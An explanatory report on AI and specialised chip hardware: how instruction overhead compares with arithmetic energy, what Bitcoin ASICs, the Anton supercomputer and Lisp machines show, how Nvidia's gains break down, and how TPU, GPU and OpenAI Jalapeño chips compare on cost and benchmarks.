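Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It estimates that training computation for leading models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ operations around the end of 2027 and the latency limit in the early 2030s. Cost may limit training runs before latency does, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ operations would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

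These limits are rough. The largest possible run depends on the square of the batch size and the square of the latency, so a threefold error in either changes the result ninefold. The model ignores broken chips and assumes that work divides evenly, both of which make it too optimistic. But Nvidia's newer systems link 72 GPUs instead of eight, which should raise the first limit.

### Epoch's Inference Performance Index

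Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip writes text, so Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026. The index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), combines chips' arithmetic speed with their memory and the links between them. It models how many tokens per second each chip can produce on a fixed set of tasks for AI agents, which work through many steps and accumulate long histories. Results are expressed relative to Nvidia's GB300.

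By this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The links between chips account for part of the difference. GB300s linked in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s linked in groups of eight, which use the same silicon.

A simple calculation shows how a chip can gain so much more than its arithmetic or bandwidth suggests. Take a hypothetical model with 500 gigabytes of weights:

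- Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The weights leave 22% of it for the KV caches of conversations.
- Seventy-two linked GB300s have about 19,300 gigabytes, of which 97% is left for conversations.
- Suppose that every chip reads its whole memory once for each round of new tokens. The GB300 then spends 4.5 times as large a share of its bandwidth on conversations, and it has 2.4 times the bandwidth.

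Each GB300 would produce about 10.6 times as many tokens as each H100, before counting any gains from faster arithmetic or lower-precision numbers. With a much smaller model, the weights would take up little memory on either system, and most of this advantage would disappear.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, calculated the growth figures given earlier by combining the index with data on chip sales. Capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Installed chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of peak arithmetic as a year earlier. This may still not have been enough. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than capacity.

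The 4.6-fold growth rate will probably not last. Much of it seems to come from replacing groups of eight chips with groups of 72, and that gain will fade once most installed chips are in large groups. The index also estimates performance from a model, and its results depend on the chosen tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures performance more directly with a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. If such measurements confirm Epoch's estimate, the price series based on peak arithmetic have understated how much more agent work a dollar spent on new chips can buy.

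## Specialised chips in video, Bitcoin mining and molecular dynamics

A chip designed for one job can use hundreds of times less energy than a general-purpose processor doing the same job. Most of a processor's energy goes to handling instructions and moving data, and a fixed circuit avoids much of that. But designers can remove this overhead only once. After specialised Bitcoin chips caught up with the newest manufacturing processes, their efficiency grew by about 26% a year, mostly because transistors kept improving.

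### The energy cost of an instruction

To add two numbers, a general-purpose processor first has to fetch an instruction and decode it. It then reads the inputs from registers (small stores beside the arithmetic units), schedules the addition and writes back the result. These steps take about the same energy whether the arithmetic is simple or complex. Horowitz (2014) gave rough figures for a 45nm chip:

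| Step | Energy (picojoules, 10⁻¹² J) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Add two 32-bit integers | 0.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 64 bits from a small on-chip memory | 10 |
| Run one complete instruction | about 70 |
| Read 64 bits from DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |

An 8-bit addition accounts for less than a thousandth of the instruction's energy, and a floating-point multiplication for about 5%. A circuit that did only the arithmetic would therefore cut energy use by a factor of about 2,300 for the addition but only 19 for the multiplication. Real circuits save less because they still have to store and move data. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania give a rule of thumb that an instruction uses about 100 times as much energy as its arithmetic.

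With power limiting performance, Horowitz expected further progress to depend on specialised circuits, designed with the help of people who know the application.

A designer can also keep the instructions and make each one do more work:

**Energy per operation ≈ energy of the arithmetic + (overhead per instruction ÷ operations per instruction)**

In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han attribute most of the efficiency of specialised chips to specialisation itself, and most of their speed to the parallel work that specialisation makes possible. They also find that memory usually takes up most of such a chip's area and power. Programmers therefore often have to change the algorithm to move less data, even if it then does more arithmetic.

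### Turning a processor into a video encoder

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, measured how much of this overhead a designer can remove from a programmable processor. They started with four general-purpose processors compressing high-definition H.264 video. By their estimate, these used about 500 times as much energy as an ASIC built for the job. That may be somewhat high, because each frame took 8.6 billion instructions at about 140 picojoules each, or 1.2 joules, which is 300 times the 4 millijoules they list for an ASIC.

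Most of the computation in video encoding is motion estimation. The encoder compares each block of 16 × 16 pixels with parts of an earlier frame, so that it can store how the block moved instead of the whole block. This requires a huge number of additions and subtractions with 8- to 16-bit integers. Each operation uses a few hundred femtojoules, well under 1% of the energy a processor uses to execute an instruction.

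No single kind of overhead explained the gap. Eliminating the energy used to fetch instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even removing everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it only 20-fold, probably because those units handle larger numbers and more kinds of operation than video needs.

Hameed and colleagues first added parallel instructions like those in ordinary CPUs and GPUs. A single instruction could then apply the same operation to 8 to 18 numbers, and the processor could start two or three instructions at a time. They also merged common sequences of operations into single instructions. These changes cut energy use tenfold, but about 90% of the remaining energy still went to overhead.

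They then built custom units for each stage of the encoder. In motion estimation, a single instruction could compare 256 pixels in one clock cycle. Custom registers supplied all the pixels at once and could shift the whole image in any direction, so the processor didn't have to reload it for the next comparison.

| Version | Energy per frame (ASIC = 1) |
|---|---|
| Four general-purpose processors | 500 |
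| With general parallel instructions | 50 |
| With custom units for each stage | 3 |

The formula above explains most of these gains. Suppose each operation uses 0.3 picojoules for arithmetic and each instruction adds a constant overhead of 140 picojoules. With 20 operations per instruction, each operation uses 7.3 picojoules in total, only 4% of it for arithmetic. With 256 operations, the total falls to 0.85 picojoules and the arithmetic share rises to 35%. Hameed and colleagues found a share of about 40% for their motion-estimation unit.

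The encoder's last step packs the results into a compact code. Because each part of the code depends on the previous one, general parallel instructions made this step only 1.1 times as fast and saved almost no energy. The step had used just 1.7% of the original energy, but without any improvement it would have limited the total saving to a factor of 59. Custom hardware cut the step's energy use eightfold.

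The method works best for simple arithmetic on data that the chip can reuse many times. Floating-point operations take about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in video, so Hameed and colleagues expected a processor with ten parallel floating-point units to be fairly close to the best possible efficiency. They also expected an ASIC to bring little benefit where memory uses most of the energy, because it would still have to read the same data. AI has workloads of both kinds, since training reuses data heavily but memory limits text generation for a single user.

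### From ordinary computers to Bitcoin chips

Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in a shared ledger. To add a block of payments and earn a reward, a computer has to find a number that gives a sufficiently small result when combined with the block's data and run twice through the SHA-256 function. The only practical method is to keep guessing. Each guess, or hash, takes a few thousand simple operations and very little memory. The operations within a hash mostly have to run in order, but guesses are independent, so a chip can work on many at once. The function also never changes, which makes it almost ideal for a fixed circuit.

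The usual measure of efficiency in Bitcoin mining is joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy used to compute a trillion hashes. It equals a machine's power in watts divided by its speed in terahashes per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* gives the example of a machine that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10 terahashes per second, and so uses 100 J/TH.

Taylor (2017) traces the hardware from home computers to specialised data centres. Most of the table comes from his figures:

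| Hardware | Billion hashes per second | Power (watts) | J/TH | Purchase price per terahash per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (Intel i7-990X) | 0.033 | 130 | 3,900,000 | – |
| GPU (AMD 7970) | 0.675 | 200 | 296,000 | $667,000 |
| Board with four FPGAs | 0.86 | 39 | 45,000 | $1,230,000 |
| Early ASIC, 130nm (2013) | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7,600 | about $150,000 |
| Antminer S9, 16nm (2016) | 13,500 | 1,323 | 98 | $156 |
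| Antminer S21 Pro (2024) | 234,000 | 3,500 | 15 | $27 |

The CPU's power figure is Intel's official rating. The last row is calculated from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which estimates how many S21 Pros someone would need to take over the network and how much power the machines would draw.

On these figures, the GPU was 13 times as efficient as the CPU. The ratio depends on the models compared, and Neumueller (2023), in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*, puts it at about six. FPGAs then improved efficiency another 6.5-fold and the first ASICs a further sixfold. From CPU to ASIC, the energy per hash fell by a factor of about 500, similar to the gap in video encoding. The ASIC's transistors were about four generations older than the AMD card's, so the comparison with GPUs understates the gain from design.

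ASIC makers then caught up with the rest of the industry by moving from 130nm to 16nm between early 2013 and mid-2015, a transition that had taken other chipmakers more than a decade. By 2016 the energy per hash had fallen another 77-fold.

Good design still mattered during this race. BitFury's 55nm chip needed about 800 J/TH, while early 28nm chips from two competitors, HashFast and CoinTerra, needed more than 1,100. BitFury had also been shipping its chips for months. Taylor considers this competition one reason HashFast and CoinTerra went out of business.

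Progress slowed once Bitcoin chips had reached the newest nodes. D-Central's *The State of Bitcoin Mining, H1 2026* (2026) puts the best machines at about 9.5 J/TH in mid-2026, ten times as efficient as the S9 of 2016. That is an improvement of about 26% a year, compared with 32 to 40% for AI chips. AI chips can also save energy by using less precise numbers, but a Bitcoin chip has to calculate SHA-256 exactly.

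Neumueller attributes the progress of Bitcoin ASICs mainly to smaller transistors and finds that this progress slowed noticeably after 2020. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that efficiency gains picked up again in 2023. Manufacturers' plans were too optimistic, however. The centre's 2025 report included a forecast of 5.5 J/TH by the end of that year, which is far more efficient than the best machines of mid-2026.

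Purchase prices show a similar pattern. A dollar spent on an S9 bought about 4,300 times as many hashes per second as a dollar spent on the GPU. The gain from the S9 to the S21 Pro was just under sixfold, or about 26% a year. These prices are only a rough guide to manufacturing cost, because sellers can charge more when miners expect to earn more.

More efficient chips did not reduce Bitcoin's total electricity use. About every two weeks, the network adjusts the difficulty of the mining puzzle so that a new block still takes about ten minutes. If all miners double their speed, they earn the same number of bitcoins as before. In the year to June 2024, the efficiency of working machines improved by 24%, but the network's electricity use rose by 17%. The Energy Mag (2026) reports preliminary survey results in which power use was growing faster than efficiency.

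### Unit errors in Bitcoin efficiency figures

Some published figures exaggerate the efficiency gains since the first ASICs. MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware* describes an early machine that performed 336 million hashes per second on 2.5 watts and gives its efficiency as 7,440,000 J/TH. Dividing 2.5 watts by 0.000336 terahashes per second gives 7,440 J/TH, a thousandth of the published figure. A modern machine at 9 J/TH is about 827 times as efficient as the early one, while the published figure implies 827,000 times.

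Taylor's article contains a smaller inconsistency. Taylor puts the best 16nm chips at 8,000 times the efficiency of GPUs, but also puts the first ASICs at 40 times the efficiency of a GPU and the 16nm chips at 100 times that of the first ASICs. Multiplying the last two figures gives 4,000, which agrees with the power and speed figures.

### Anton and the speed of a single simulation

Molecular dynamics simulates how the atoms in a molecule, such as a protein, move. The computer calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. A step typically covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one millisecond takes 400 billion steps. Many processors can share the work within a step, but the steps must run in order. Adding processors stops helping once they spend most of each step waiting for data from one another.

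D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, completed Anton, a supercomputer for molecular dynamics, in 2008. It had 512 ASICs, each with 32 fixed circuits for calculating the forces between pairs of atoms, which is most of the arithmetic in a simulation. Programmable cores handled the parts of the simulation that researchers were more likely to change. A custom network carried small messages between the chips with very little delay.

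Anton simulated about 16 microseconds of molecular time per day for a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, which required computing a time step every 13 microseconds of real time. Anton 2, from 2014, reached 85 microseconds per day, or one step every 2.5 microseconds. D. E. Shaw Research reported that this was 180 times as fast as any general-purpose supercomputer or commercially available hardware. In 2021 it reported that Anton 3 was more than 100 times as fast as other supercomputers.

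The laboratory kept this lead by improving the design and moving to newer manufacturing processes. The first Anton used 90nm chips, the second 40nm and the third 7nm. The 2021 comparison predates Nvidia's H100, so the lead over GPUs may have narrowed. But more arithmetic per chip helps only a little when communication limits the speed of each step.

Anton's advantage is that it finishes one long simulation quickly. A high-end GPU from 2022 simulates the same 23,558 atoms at roughly 1.5 microseconds per day. Anton 2 is nearly 60 times as fast, but it uses 512 chips, so each contributes only 0.17 microseconds per day, about a ninth of what the newer GPU does. A researcher who needs hundreds of separate, short simulations can run them on separate GPUs and has little use for Anton.

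Some AI hardware also has the fast communication that molecular dynamics needs. In 2024 researchers from Cerebras and several US national laboratories simulated 800,000 metal atoms on a wafer-sized chip that Cerebras sells for AI. The chip completed 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Metals are easier to simulate than proteins because distant atoms in a metal have almost no effect on one another, so this result doesn't show whether the chip would match Anton on proteins.

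### When general-purpose hardware won

Lisp machines were computers built to run Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s. They tagged each piece of data with its type, and the hardware checked these tags while doing the arithmetic. Ordinary processors needed extra instructions for the same checks. But by the late 1980s, cheaper workstations with good compilers ran Lisp about as fast. Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

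Lisp machines could gain much less from specialised hardware than video or Bitcoin chips could. They still had to fetch and run a program's instructions one after another, so the special hardware removed only part of the overhead. Manufacturers had also sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988, too few to pay for the frequent redesigns that mass-market processors received.

General-purpose processors were also improving quickly. If a specialised chip stays the same while general chips improve at a steady rate, its lead disappears after:

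**Years = ln(initial lead) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement of general chips)**

| Initial lead | General chips improve by 50% a year | General chips improve by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 10 times | 5.7 years | 12.6 years |
| 100 times | 11.4 years | 25.3 years |

When the speed of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year, a specialised chip with a threefold lead was hardly worth building, because designing and selling a new machine could take most of the time that general processors needed to catch up. Slower progress in general chips makes a small lead more useful.

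Specialised hardware can also fail commercially because buyers already own something good enough. In 2006 Ageia began selling PhysX, a card that calculated how objects move and collide in video games. Nvidia bought Ageia two years later and moved its software to GPUs, which many players already had. A separate card therefore had to offer a large improvement to justify its price.

In Bitcoin mining, GPUs competed well with FPGAs for a similar reason. GPUs were mass-market products on newer nodes. The FPGA board in the table above costs 85% more for the same speed, but it uses much less power. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity savings would cover the price difference in about 1.3 years, which fits Taylor's estimate of a year or two. ASICs arrived soon afterwards and made both unprofitable, so many FPGA buyers had little time to recover the extra cost.

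### Separating better design from better transistors

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, asked how much specialised chips improve after the initial jump, and why. They split each improvement into two factors:

**Total gain = gain from better transistors × gain from better design**

To estimate the first factor, they collected data on 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs and modelled how much performance a chip's node, area, clock speed and power should allow. They attributed any further gain to design, which here includes algorithms and software as well as circuits.

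For Bitcoin ASICs, the number of hashes per second per mm² rose 510-fold between the first 130nm chips and the 16nm chips of 2016. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attribute a factor of 307 to transistors and only 1.7 to design. The design factor didn't improve at all in the last two years of their data. They found the same pattern in other mature applications:

| Application | Total gain in performance | Gain from design |
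|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs, 130nm to 16nm | 510 times | 1.7 times |
| Video-decoding ASICs, 180nm to 28nm | up to 64 times | none for the fastest chips |
| GPUs running games, 65nm to 16nm | 13–16 times | 1.0–1.6 times |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs, 28nm to 20nm | 9–24 times | up to 6 times |

A fixed task offers only a limited number of worthwhile improvements. In Bitcoin mining, one of the few shortcuts was ASICBoost, which shares part of the work between guesses and saves about 20%. A company can use such a shortcut only once. Similarly, according to an article from SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, adding parallel units speeds up a chip only while manufacturers can supply more transistors and the chip has enough power to run them.

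Neural network chips gained more from design because the field was young and researchers were still finding ways to do the same calculation with fewer multiplications. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off too as the methods matured.

Nvidia's AI chips since then are consistent with that prediction, at least for a fixed number format. The number of 16-bit operations per second per transistor rose almost tenfold from the P100 to the H100, reaching about 12,400, and is about 12,000 on the GB300 generation.

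A chip with a low design factor may still have needed design work, because the formula doesn't fully separate the effects of design and transistors. If an engineer finds a way to use ten times as many transistors efficiently, the gain counts as coming from the transistors, although it also took design work. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out that keeping the design factor constant on a larger chip requires new architectures and programming methods. In their GPU data, the first design on a new node usually made poorer use of its transistors than the last design on the old one.

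### How far the limit has moved

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also estimated how good specialised chips could become once transistors stopped improving. Based on a 2017 industry roadmap, they assumed that 5nm would be the last node, then extended past trends to it. Their optimistic projection has performance or efficiency rising in proportion to what the transistors allow. Their pessimistic projection has it rising only with the logarithm of what the transistors allow, because large chips become harder to use well.

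| Application | Further gain in performance | Further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin ASICs | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |
| Video-decoding ASICs | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
| GPUs running games | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |

Most of these forecasts have ranges so wide that they are hard to prove wrong, but the Bitcoin forecast can be tested. The study projected a final efficiency of 24 to 82 billion hashes per joule, which equals 41 to 12 joules per terahash (J/TH). The S21 Pro of 2024 falls within that range at 15 J/TH, but the best machines of 2026 use about 9.5 J/TH, which is already better than the projected limit of 12.

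That doesn't contradict the study's main finding, because 5nm was not the last node. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, the most advanced mining chips had reached 3nm by 2024. The newest machines also use water cooling. Fuchs and Wentzlaff set the limit too low mainly because transistors kept improving for longer than they expected.

If transistors stop improving, a specialised chip could keep its lead over general-purpose hardware for much longer, but its owner would depend on the same task remaining useful for that long. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) recommends adding limited flexibility to specialised circuits so that one circuit can serve several purposes. This saves chip area and makes the chip less likely to become obsolete while it still works.

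## Custom AI chips against GPUs

Nvidia's AI GPUs now do most of their arithmetic in fixed circuits for multiplying matrices, so a custom chip such as Google's TPU can't repeat the hundredfold gains of the first custom chips for video and Bitcoin mining. In 2026 tests, the TPU v7 produced up to 50% more text per dollar than Nvidia's B200, mainly because it cost less per hour. Designing a chip pays off for a few very large buyers, but most others still have good reasons to use GPUs.

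### Matrix units and systolic arrays

An ordinary GPU instruction multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. As in a CPU, fetching the instruction and its inputs takes much more energy than the arithmetic. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, using figures for an old 45nm process. Nvidia reduced its share by adding instructions that do more work at once:

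| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% |
| Sum of four products | 6 | 500% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 27% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 19% |

Dally lists overheads of 22% and 16% for the two matrix instructions, apparently as shares of total energy. The 16-bit version multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiply-adds. Including the overhead, each multiply-add uses about 2.2 picojoules, compared with 31.5 when it is issued as a separate instruction.

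A TPU does the same job with a systolic array, a large grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Each multiplier holds one weight of the AI model. Inputs move through the grid from left to right, and sums move from top to bottom. Take a small grid with the weights 2 and 3 in the top row and 4 and 5 in the bottom row, and the inputs 6 and 7:

- In step 1, the 6 enters at the top left. The multiplier there calculates 6 × 2 = 12 and passes the 12 down.
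- In step 2, the 6 moves right, and the next multiplier passes down 6 × 3 = 18. Meanwhile the 7 enters at the bottom left, where 7 × 4 = 28 joins the 12 from above. The first result, 40, leaves the grid.
- In step 3, the 7 moves right, where 7 × 5 = 35 joins the 18. The second result, 53, leaves the grid.

The next pair of inputs follows one step behind, so all four multipliers soon work at every step. None of them has to fetch an instruction or store a partial sum in memory.

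The TPU v7 multiplies matrices on a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. At each step, the grid takes in only 256 new numbers but performs 65,536 multiplications. But a large grid wastes capacity on matrices that don't fill it. A matrix with 300 columns needs two passes, which leaves 41% of the grid's columns idle on average. Nvidia's matrix units are smaller, so they waste less capacity on such matrices but have to read their inputs more often.

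*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's H100 and B200 generations as true accelerators for transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. By that description, these GPUs are specialised chips, as custom AI chips are.

### From 32 bits to 4

Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by long multiplication takes 32 × 32 single-bit products, sixteen times as many as the 8 × 8 needed for two 8-bit numbers. The energy used by real circuits follows this ratio closely. In the figures that Dally takes from Horowitz, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2. Shorter numbers also use less memory and bandwidth.

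Neural networks tolerate the lost precision because each result is a sum of thousands of products, so many of the rounding errors cancel. But four bits can represent only 16 values, too few to cover both very small and very large weights. Chips therefore let a small group of numbers share a scaling factor. If 32 numbers share an 8-bit factor, it adds only a quarter of a bit to each.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

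The peak speed of a single Nvidia chip rose from about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012 to 4,000 trillion with the H100. Dally split this thousandfold gain into four causes. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, then extended the list to the B200:

| Cause | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 times | 32 times |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times |
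| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Larger chip | – | 2 times |
| **Product** | **1,000 times** | **4,800 times** |

These gains are per chip, not per dollar, and the chips have become much more expensive. The last factor comes from joining two of the largest possible dies, so the buyer gets twice the speed from twice the silicon. The operations counted also differ in precision, from 32-bit in 2012 to 8-bit on the H100 and 4-bit on the B200.

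Complex instructions gave Nvidia its largest gain from circuit design, but it can't repeat that gain. Overhead now takes only 16% of the energy used by an 8-bit matrix instruction, so removing it would save at most 16%.

Number formats can shrink from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1, if AI models still work with so little precision. Designers can also make better use of the same number of bits. Dally proposes storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition and spaces the available values more evenly in relative terms. In his example, the largest rounding error with 4 bits falls from 33% with ordinary integers to 9% with logarithms. Addition becomes harder, because the chip has to convert the logarithms back first.

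Chips could gain more from sparsity, but the gain depends on the model. The H100 can skip two out of every four weights if both are zero, so a developer has to set half the weights to zero without making the model noticeably worse. Epoch AI's peak figures exclude this gain. Dally hopes to skip more weights, and also inputs that are zero. Manufacturing improvements will probably continue to add small gains, as the roadmaps suggest.

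A small Nvidia test chip gives some idea of how much more efficient AI chips could become. It performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, compared with about 9 trillion 8-bit operations for the H100. But it reached that figure with half of its inputs at zero and at 0.46 volts, the lowest voltage in its range. At that voltage it presumably ran at its minimum clock speed of 152 MHz, less than a tenth of its 1,760 MHz maximum. In 2024 Dally expected improvements in sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware about another ten times as efficient.

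### The first TPU

Google began designing chips because it calculated in 2013 that it would need twice as many data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It built the TPU instead, at a fixed cost that experts put at tens of millions of dollars (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*).

In 2017 Google reported that its TPU, a chip that could run only neural networks, gave a performance gain equal to seven years of Moore's law. If performance doubles every two years, that is a factor of about 11, close to the roughly tenfold speedup that Thompson and Spanuth cite for a range of applications. Competing chips at the time had no comparable matrix units, but Nvidia began adding them to its GPUs the same year, so the early TPU results are weak evidence of the gap between custom chips and GPUs today.

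### Computation per dollar on a common price basis

Epoch AI's figures for late 2025 seem to show that custom chips are still far ahead of GPUs in peak performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much per dollar as an H100 priced at $26,000, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Like the 49% trend, these figures multiply peak operations by bit width and don't measure performance on any workload.

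However, Epoch AI uses procurement costs for Google and Amazon but selling prices for Nvidia. At the 70% margin in Bernstein's model, producing an Nvidia chip costs roughly 30% of its price. Dividing Nvidia's figures by 0.3 puts all the chips close to production cost:

| Chip | Epoch's figure (H100 at sale price = 1) | With Nvidia's margin removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
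| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The TPU v6e's lead over the GB200, which went on sale at about the same time, disappears. The newer GB300 does better than both custom chips. The GB300's figure would be 5.8 with a margin of 60% and 9.3 with a margin of 75%. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google and Amazon, because their costs still include the profit of partners such as Broadcom, which helps produce the TPU.

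Custom chips and GPUs can also be compared by sale price. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that TPUs are becoming a hardware business as well as a cloud service. The AI company Anthropic agreed to buy about 400,000 TPU v7 chips for around $10 billion, according to LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*. That is about $25,000 per chip, possibly including some of the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates a TPU v7 as equivalent to about 2.3 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic.

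At these prices, a dollar buys 2.4 times as many 8-bit operations per second from a TPU v7 as from an H100, and 1.5 times as many as from a GB300, which costs about $42,000 by Epoch's figures. But the TPU v7 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, and the GB300 performs 4-bit operations about three times as fast as 8-bit ones. A buyer whose model works with 4 bits therefore gets about twice as many operations per dollar from the GB300 as from the TPU v7.

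Avoiding Nvidia's margin is also a one-time saving. Even if Nvidia sold its chips at production cost, the same money would buy only 3.3 times as many. Buyers can get part of this saving without switching chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI got about 30% off its computing hardware just because it could have switched to TPUs.

### Tests of the TPU v7

Peak speeds don't account for memory, communication or software. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that measures how many tokens a system produces while serving each user at a given speed. In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first outside results for the TPU v7 in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*.

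The test ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion weights. Prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and answers about 1,000. All chips used 8-bit numbers. The price was the estimated hourly cost for a large company other than Google to own and run each chip. SemiAnalysis published the results, but Google and its software partners had tuned the TPU for this model.

| | TPU v7 | B200 | B300 |
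|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |

At the slower speed, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, mostly because it cost less per hour. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* gives an hourly cost of $1.73 for a B200, and a companion page gives $2.26 for a B300. Together with the test results, these figures imply about $1.21 for the TPU. The TPU therefore produced only about 5% more tokens per hour than the B200, but the B200 cost 43% more per hour. At 100 tokens per second per user, the TPU produced about 14% fewer tokens than the B200 and was cheaper per token only because of its lower hourly cost.

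A rough calculation that excludes both designers' profit suggests that the TPU is also somewhat cheaper to build and run than the B200. In Bernstein's breakdown, GPUs without their memory make up 36% of the cost of a data centre. Removing a 70% margin from that part would lower the total by 25% and bring a B200 down to about $1.30 an hour. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's own cost for a TPU at $1.03. At these costs, the TPU would produce about 33% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the slower speed, but only 8% more at the faster one. However, Bernstein's breakdown is for a newer generation of Nvidia hardware.

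The B200 was cheaper in a few settings, such as when users waited about 30 seconds for a complete answer. In the setting with the TPU's largest lead, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token on the TPU, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200.

Nvidia's rack-sized GB300 systems did better than its eight-chip systems. They can assign separate chips to processing prompts and generating answers, which the TPU's public software could not yet do well. At medium response times, they delivered about 30% more output per dollar than the TPU, even when the TPU was priced at Google's internal cost. Nvidia also led when its chips used 4-bit numbers, though this somewhat reduced the quality of the answers.

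Two months later, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) tested the TPU on agent work, with long conversations of many turns. On the open model GLM-5.2 with 8-bit numbers, the TPU delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips were still cheaper on that model with 4-bit numbers. On Qwen3.5, once the TPU could also handle prompts and answers on separate chips, it beat the GB300 at 8 bits and matched it at 4.

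Companies that develop open serving software submitted two of the four results, for the models Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, which store their weights in 4 bits. On Kimi K3, the TPU roughly matched the GB300 racks. Nvidia responded to the Qwen3.5 result with a new 4-bit submission, but by SemiAnalysis's figures the TPU still delivered 1.64 times as much per dollar across most speeds. Such rapid changes mean these tests measure the current software almost as much as the chips. Trainium results are still to come.

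### OpenAI's Jalapeño

In August 2026, OpenAI published the first results for its own chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with Broadcom to run language models. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests on three open models, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, used a 4-bit format.

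The results are per kilowatt of the chips' rated power, not per dollar. Jalapeño's rating is 700 watts, compared with 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by these ratings gives the speed of each chip:

| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's peak output per kilowatt (Nvidia = 1) | Jalapeño's peak output per chip (Nvidia = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
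| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

The GB300 is faster per chip than OpenAI's Jalapeño, as TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* notes, but it uses twice the power. OpenAI cares most about power because it can buy more chips than it has the electricity to run.

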